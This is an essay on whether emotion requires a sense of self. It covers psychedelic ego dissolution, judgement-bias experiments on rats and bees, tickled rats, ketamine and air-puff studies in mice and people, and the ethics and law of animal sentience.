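Psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin can change the sense of self much more. At high doses, some people report that the boundary between themselves and the world disappeared, or that for a while there was no "me". A widely used questionnaire distinguishes "oceanic boundlessness", a blissful sense of unity, from "dread of ego dissolution", which includes panic at losing control. In 2020 Natasha Mason and colleagues compared psilocybin with a placebo in 60 volunteers and found that pleasant and frightening experiences of dissolution were associated with different chemical changes in the brain.

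The terror is poor evidence that emotion can occur without a sense of self, because someone who is terrified of disappearing still seems to think of herself as the one who will disappear. The bliss is harder for LeDoux and Brown to explain. On their view, if people had really stopped representing who they were, their joy should have stopped being an emotion, and few of them would agree that it had. LeDoux and Brown could reply that some of the self-schema was still active, or that people constructed the joy afterwards, once they had recovered a self to attribute it to. Everyone who reports such an experience does so later and remembers it as something that happened to them. So the reports weaken the self-schema requirement without refuting it, and they don't show that the thinner sense of ownership was ever absent.

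### Which version survives

The claim that self-reflection is necessary still holds for shame, guilt and pride, and probably for the kind of embarrassment Lewis studied. Self-reflection also helps people work out what they feel and what to do about it, which may be why the amnesic patients' unexplained sadness lasted so long.

LeDoux and Brown extend the requirement for a sense of self to all emotional experience. Studies of infants and brain disease don't support this for fear, sadness and joy, but none of these cases removes the self-schema cleanly enough to refute it. Ordinary life may provide a better objection. Bonn points to psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's research on "flow", a state of complete absorption in an activity, and says that thinking about oneself often interferes with the best experiences. Lewis also thinks people are usually better off not thinking about themselves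 in the middle of a task. But if he is right that feelings are thoughts about oneself, a climber absorbed in a difficult route feels no joy until she stops to consider how she is doing, whereas many climbers would say that stopping to do this ends the joy.

A weaker claim is that every feeling must seem, without reflection, to belong to the creature that has it. Depersonalisation gives this some support, though reports from people who have taken psychedelics leave it in doubt. But a creature could meet this condition without an idea of itself, so the claim would not rule out feelings in newborns.

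## Whether animals have lasting emotional states, and what that means for their welfare

Unlike human newborns, rats never become able to say how they feel, so anyone who wants to know whether a rat is in a bad mood has to infer it from the rat's behaviour, body and choices.

### Inferring a state from its parts

Most researchers on animal emotion take the componential approach, which treats an emotion as a set of changes that tend to happen together. Paul and colleagues list five: changes in feeling, thinking, readiness to act, outward expression and the body. Researchers can measure all of these in an animal except the feeling, without first deciding whether the animal has any feelings. *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* (Kret, Massen and de Waal, 2022) describes rhesus macaques that saw a person in a lab coat holding a catching net. The monkeys' noses grew colder, and they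 often bared their teeth.

However, the five changes don't always occur together. In the neurofeedback study of people who feared animals, sweating fell while reported fear hardly changed, so a cold nose doesn't prove that a monkey feels afraid. Mendl (2026), in *Shared feelings?*, accepts that researchers can only infer the conscious part of an emotion.

Mendl, Neville and Paul (2022), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe how researchers infer animal emotions from human ones. Researchers may assume that other mammals share a human emotion such as fear, look in animals for the bodily changes that accompany people's reports of emotion, or put an animal in a situation that should be bad for it. All of these methods can mislead. People often mistake a primate's grimace for a happy smile. Many people fear unfamiliar places in the dark, but rats are active at night and should be more afraid of brightly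 lit open spaces. What is true of people is also less likely to be true of more distantly related species.

Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, define animal affect without mentioning human emotions. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. Rewards and signs of reward produce positive affect, and punishers produce negative affect. A single event causes a brief state like an emotion, and a run of good or bad events causes a longer one like a mood. This gives researchers something to measure in almost any animal that can learn. But cocaine users who worked for doses they couldn't feel would also meet the definition, and Paul and Mendl accept that such a state need not be conscious.

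### Pessimistic rats

The most widely used test of mood in animals is based on the finding that anxious and depressed people tend to expect the worst when a situation is ambiguous. In 2004 Mendl and two colleagues tested whether rats do the same. They taught rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and not to press it when they heard another, to avoid 30 seconds of noise. For the next nine days, they unpredictably disrupted the cages of some of the rats. On any given day they might tilt the cage, leave the bedding damp, put in a strange rat or do nothing. The other rats' cages stayed as they were. The researchers then played tones with pitches between the two that the rats had learned.

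The rats from the disrupted cages were slower to press the lever after the food tone and the ambiguous tones closest to it. They also pressed it less often, though this difference may have been due to chance. They ate as fast and moved about as much as the other rats, so they were not simply less hungry or more sluggish. But the statistics imply that there were only nine rats, and the rats from the disrupted cages were slower even after the food tone, which wasn't ambiguous.

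A later experiment from the same group, *Housing conditions affect rat responses to two types of ambiguity* (Parker, Paul and colleagues, 2014), had the opposite result. Rats in ordinary housing made more pessimistic choices than rats in unpredictable housing, and they also behaved more anxiously in two standard tests, an open arena and a raised maze. The pessimism therefore matched the other signs of anxiety, and the researchers had guessed wrong about which housing was worse. This is mildly encouraging for the choice test, but it shows the risk of assuming that we know what an animal minds.

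More than 200 studies have used the judgement-bias test, according to Mendl. Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*, combined 71 of them, covering 22 species. On average, animals in better conditions judged ambiguous signals more optimistically. The effect was small across all the signals and larger without the ones the animals had been trained on, as we would expect if mood matters most when the evidence is unclear. Drugs shift the bias too. Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, found larger effects from drugs that cause anxiety or low mood than from drugs that relieve them. However, antidepressants that act on the adrenaline system made animals more pessimistic.

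The link with human mood also needs more research. According to *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research*, nobody has validated the human version of the test in patients with depression.

### Shaken bees

If a pessimistic bias shows that a rat is anxious, it is hard to say why it shouldn't show the same about a bee. In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases* (2011), Bateson, Desire and colleagues trained honeybees on two mixtures of the same two smells. One mixture came with sugar water, and the other with bitter quinine or, for some bees, weaker sugar water. Bees stick out their mouthparts when they expect food, so the researchers could see what each bee expected. They then shook about half the bees for a minute, roughly as a honey badger digging into a nest might. Within five minutes, they began testing all the bees on both mixtures and three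 intermediate ones.

The 78 shaken bees were less likely than the 69 others to stick out their mouthparts for the bad smell and for the new smell closest to it. They responded to the good smell as often as before, so the shaking had not simply reduced their appetite. Other shaken bees had less dopamine and serotonin in their blood. Bateson and colleagues make no claim about what bees feel, but they call it inconsistent to treat the bias as confirming anxiety in dogs or rats but not in bees.

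The largest effect was on a smell the bees already knew, so shaking may have made the bees better at telling the smells apart rather than more pessimistic. Some of the unshaken bees still responded to the bad smell as if it meant food.

Experiments on optimism have a similar problem. Bumblebees that have just had an unexpected drop of sugar fly sooner to flowers of an ambiguous colour, but *Do Insects Have Emotions?* points out that earlier writers would have called this an increase in appetite. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* replies that motivation is itself a mental state, so explaining the behaviour by appetite merely replaces one emotional explanation with another. That reply seems inadequate, because an animal can be keener to feed without being in a better mood.

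Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, propose an explanation based on learning. Animals that have learned to choose one colour and avoid another often favour colours a little further from the bad one, which psychologists call peak shift. Suppose a bee learns that a bluish green means sugar and blue means only water. It may then visit purer greens as much as the bluish green it was trained on. Strang and Muth gave some bees a drop of sugar before testing them on six colours. Those bees visited the colour between the two trained ones more often, as an optimist would, but tended to visit the colour on the far side of the good one less often. The sugar seemed to have weakened the peak shift. It made no difference to other bees trained on the good colour alone, which had no bad colour to shift away from. Each experiment had only 32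 bees, so a small effect could have been missed.

### Making a bee choose

Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, tried to separate expectation from appetite and arousal. They trained 48 bumblebees to enter one of two chambers depending on the colour of a screen. One colour meant strong sugar water in one chamber, and another meant weaker sugar water in the other. The wrong chamber held plain water. Before each test they shook a third of the bees, trapped a third under a sponge on a mechanical arm for three seconds, and left the rest alone. Then they showed each bee the two trained colours and three in between.

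Every bee made a choice every time, so a loss of interest couldn't explain the results. The stressed bees went to the chamber for strong sugar less often. Procenko and colleagues fitted this formula to the choices:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(B − C)/σ))

P is the probability that a bee chooses the chamber for strong sugar. C is the colour, from 1 for the one that meant strong sugar to 5 for the one that meant weak sugar. B is the point on this scale where the bee is equally likely to go either way, and σ measures how unreliably it judges the colour. Stress left σ at about 0.56 but moved B from 3.38 in the undisturbed bees to 2.55 in the shaken ones and 2.68 in the trapped ones. For the middle colour, C is 3, so an undisturbed bee has (3.38 − 3)/0.56 = 0.68, which gives a probability of 66 per cent. The same calculation gives these figures for the three ambiguous colours:

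| Colour on the screen | Undisturbed | Shaken | Trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer to strong sugar | 92% | 73% | 77% |
| Middle | 66% | 31% | 36% |
| Nearer to weak sugar | 25% | 7% | 9% |

Trapped bees also made up their minds faster than undisturbed ones. In a test that measured only speed, they would have looked like optimists.

This is the best evidence so far that stress changes what an insect expects, not just how eager or alert it is. The change is oddly large, though. Strong sugar was on offer in half of the training trials, but if the stressed bees valued the two kinds of sugar as the undisturbed ones did, they behaved as if it was on offer in only 6 per cent. The experimenter also knew which bees were stressed, though it is hard to misjudge which chamber a bee has entered.

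Mendl describes a 2025 experiment in which bumblebees were quicker to visit ambiguous flowers after spending 30 seconds with a bee that had just drunk sugar, although they had drunk nothing themselves. The meeting had no effect in the dark. Mendl thinks the experiment shows that positive affect can spread from bee to bee, but leaves open whether the bees feel anything.

### Tickled rats

The evidence for good moods in rats is older. In the late 1990s Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf found that young rats chirp at 50 kilohertz when tickled, as they also do in play. These chirps are too high for people to hear. The rats follow the hand that tickled them and learn to do things that bring on more tickling, so tickling is a reward by Paul and Mendl's definition.

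In 2012 Rafał Rygula and colleagues combined tickling with the judgement-bias test. They taught rats to press one lever for food after one tone and another lever to avoid a shock after a second tone. They then tickled some rats and only handled others, just before testing them with a tone in between. The tickled rats were more likely to treat this tone as a sign of food, and the researchers linked this optimism to the chirping. The hand-following, the chirps and the choices therefore all suggest a positive state, which is the kind of agreement the componential approach looks for. In 2016 Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht reported that rats chirped much less when tickled on a high platform under bright light. A simple reflex would probably depend less on whether the rat felt safe. Panksepp called the chirping a kind of laughter, which goes beyond the evidence, but the rats do like being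 tickled in the sense that they come back for more.

### Puffs of air

Researchers cannot compare the behaviour of rats and bees with reports of what they feel. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025) gave people and mice the same series of brief, mildly annoying puffs of air to the eye. Both blinked immediately, then kept the eye partly closed for a while. Kauvar and colleagues regard the blink as a reflex and the later squint as a sign of an emotion state.

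To separate the two, they used ketamine, an anaesthetic that in low doses leaves people awake but emotionally blunted and detached from themselves. Four volunteers received ketamine on one visit and salt water on another. After the salt water, they found the puffs unpleasant. After the ketamine, they still blinked and noticed the puffs, but they squinted less and mostly stopped minding. Mice given ketamine also kept blinking but squinted less. The mice could be given many more puffs than the people, so the researchers could look for something like a mood. The mice's squint grew over a series of eight puffs and faded slowly after the last one, and for a while they were less interested in a reward.

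The researchers recorded from electrodes in the brains of people awaiting treatment for epilepsy, and from thousands of single cells in mice. In both species, a signal about the puff spread across the brain almost immediately, followed by slower activity that outlasted the puff. Ketamine left the fast signal intact but shortened the slow activity. In the mice, the slow activity built up from puff to puff and took tens of seconds to fade. Under ketamine, each puff still raised it, but it faded before the next puff could add to it, as the faster signal did in the experiments on aggressive mice.

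Only seven of the 14 patients in the main analysis met its conditions, including that their squint had weakened under ketamine and recovered afterwards. The recordings show what happens in the brain when the drug works, but not how often it works. Some of the other patients were taking epilepsy drugs that may have blocked ketamine's effect. Ketamine also shortened the mice's lingering response to a neutral tone, so the slow activity may be a general way of holding on to recent events. Neither diazepam, which calms anxiety, nor buprenorphine, a painkiller, reduced the squint while sparing the blink as ketamine did. We might have expected one of them to if the squint measured distress.

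### Which tests these states pass

Anderson and Adolphs's criteria make it possible to compare these results. I have left out priority, which none of the experiments set out to test:

| State | Valence | Persistence | Scalability | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats in disrupted cages | Negative, though a later study found the reverse | At least two hours after the last disturbance | Not tested | Yes, from housing to judgements about tones |
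| Tickled rats | Positive | Beyond the end of the tickling | Not clearly tested | Yes, from touch to judgements about tones |
| Stressed bees | Negative | Minutes | Not tested | Yes, shaking and trapping had similar effects |
| Mice after air puffs | Negative | Tens of seconds | Yes, grows with more puffs | Yes, less interest in a reward |

The mice come closest to meeting all the criteria. The bees do better than one might expect of an insect, but their judgement bias lasted only minutes, and nobody has shown that more shaking makes them more pessimistic.

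None of these results requires self-reflection. A rat can expect no food after an ambiguous tone without seeing itself as unlucky, and the formula for the bees' choices has no term for a bee's idea of itself. But the experiments weren't designed to show that self-reflection was absent, and one finding from the air-puff study could support the view that emotion depends on a sense of self. The more detached from themselves people felt on ketamine, the more it reduced their squint, which resembles the flat emotions of people with depersonalisation disorder. Yet ketamine also reduced the squint in mice, which presumably have no sense of their own life story, so if a sense of self matters here, it is probably the implicit kind.

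Some animals may also be capable of a little self-reflection. Kret and colleagues cite experiments in which rhesus monkeys seem to know whether they remember something. The researchers think these findings make it premature to deny that monkeys are conscious of their emotions, but acknowledge that some scientists remain sceptical. Knowing that one has forgotten something is also different from knowing that one is sad.

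### Naming an animal's state

Kret and colleagues distinguish emotions from feelings in much the same way as van Heijst and colleagues. They think researchers can infer emotions from behaviour, hormones and choices, but that feelings remain mostly private, even in people. People may say "I'm fine" out of politeness, or see a therapist to find out what they feel. So the difference between studying people and apes is smaller than it seems.

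LeDoux advises using neutral terms such as "defensive behaviour" for animals. Kret and colleagues cite the philosopher Kristin Andrews's objection that inventing new words for animals makes it harder to compare them with humans. Paul and colleagues compromise by writing "fear-like", which leaves open whether the animal feels anything.

The two sides disagree about what to assume when the evidence is inconclusive, as well as about words. Kret and colleagues imagine a chimpanzee that stares at a snake, gives soft alarm calls and slowly backs away. They think LeDoux would assume that unconscious processes control this behavior until someone proves otherwise, because that is the simplest account of the chimpanzee's mind. They prefer the simplest account of its evolution. If two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, they probably do so for similar reasons, because it would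 take an extra evolutionary change for only one of them to feel afraid.

This argument is good for chimpanzees and gets weaker for species less closely related to us. Kret and colleagues take no view on whether invertebrates have feelings. Their reasoning also partly answers Bateson and colleagues, because the same bias can be better evidence of felt anxiety in a dog than in a bee. Kret and colleagues use the word "emotion" more broadly than "feeling", and would apply it to any species that shows bodily or behavioural responses to good and bad things. Taken literally, that would include an earthworm that recoils from salt.

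### Does suffering need a developed self?

Birch argues that an animal that feels good or bad has interests that matter morally, whether or not it can classify its feelings. On his view, even if Barrett is right that emotions require abstract concepts, and most animals therefore have no emotions, it does not follow that their welfare matters less. Several very different ethical theories support him. Utilitarians care about pleasure and pain. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, thinks that animals value things through feeling good or bad, and that we must respect the ends they value. Nussbaum, whose theory of emotion rests on judgement, thinks we can wrong any creature that is drawn towards what seems good to it and feels averse to what seems bad. She thinks nobody can treat a plant unjustly, even though it can fail to flourish.

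Birch argues that feelings can be rich in several ways, so feelings without concepts aren't necessarily poorer and shouldn't automatically count for less. People probably sort their feelings into finer categories than dogs do. But a dog might notice smaller changes in how bad it feels, and nobody knows whether its worst pain is more or less intense than ours. Birch thinks intensity arguably matters most to a utilitarian. Categories of emotion are still useful in practice, because a frightened pig and a bored pig need different kinds of help.

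The contrary view is that suffering requires a subject who can understand what is happening to her. In 1982 the physician Eric Cassell argued that people suffer when they feel that something threatens to destroy them as persons. Patients can bear severe pain if they know what it is and that it will end, while a milder pain may be unbearable if they think it is cancer. This is convincing about one kind of suffering. A cow with an infected hoof doesn't worry about who will look after her calves, but she also can't reassure herself that a vet is coming. The amnesic patients who couldn't remember why they were sad stayed sad for longer than healthy people did, so a creature that understands less may sometimes suffer more. The possibility that the hoof hurts is reason enough to treat it, whether or not we call that suffering.

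The philosopher Peter Carruthers has a more radical objection. Paul and colleagues report that, on his higher-order theory, experience requires sophisticated thoughts about one's own mental states, so most animals probably have no experiences. If so, an injured hoof doesn't hurt in the way that matters to Birch. Birch accepts that a theory this demanding could rule out feelings in a wide range of animals. But other higher-order theorists require much less, and LeDoux himself now thinks that all mammals may have a basic form of consciousness. Carruthers's view is a weak basis for neglecting animals, because if it is wrong, we would be ignoring a great deal of pain.

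Scientists have responded to this uncertainty in recent public statements by lowering the standard of proof. In the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, neuroscientists including Panksepp stated that mammals, birds and some other animals have the brain structures that generate consciousness. This was a bold claim, because researchers disagree about which structures those are. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Birch helped to launch in 2024, is more careful. It reports strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It adds that ignoring this possibility is irresponsible when making decisions that affect an animal.

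Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and lobsters, but not insects. It set up a committee to report on whether ministers take proper account of animals' welfare. A realistic possibility is a low standard, and neither the declaration nor the law settles how much expense it justifies. Some precautions cost very little. Companies sell bumblebees by the colony, and given how shaking affects them, it would make sense to pack the boxes to travel smoothly.
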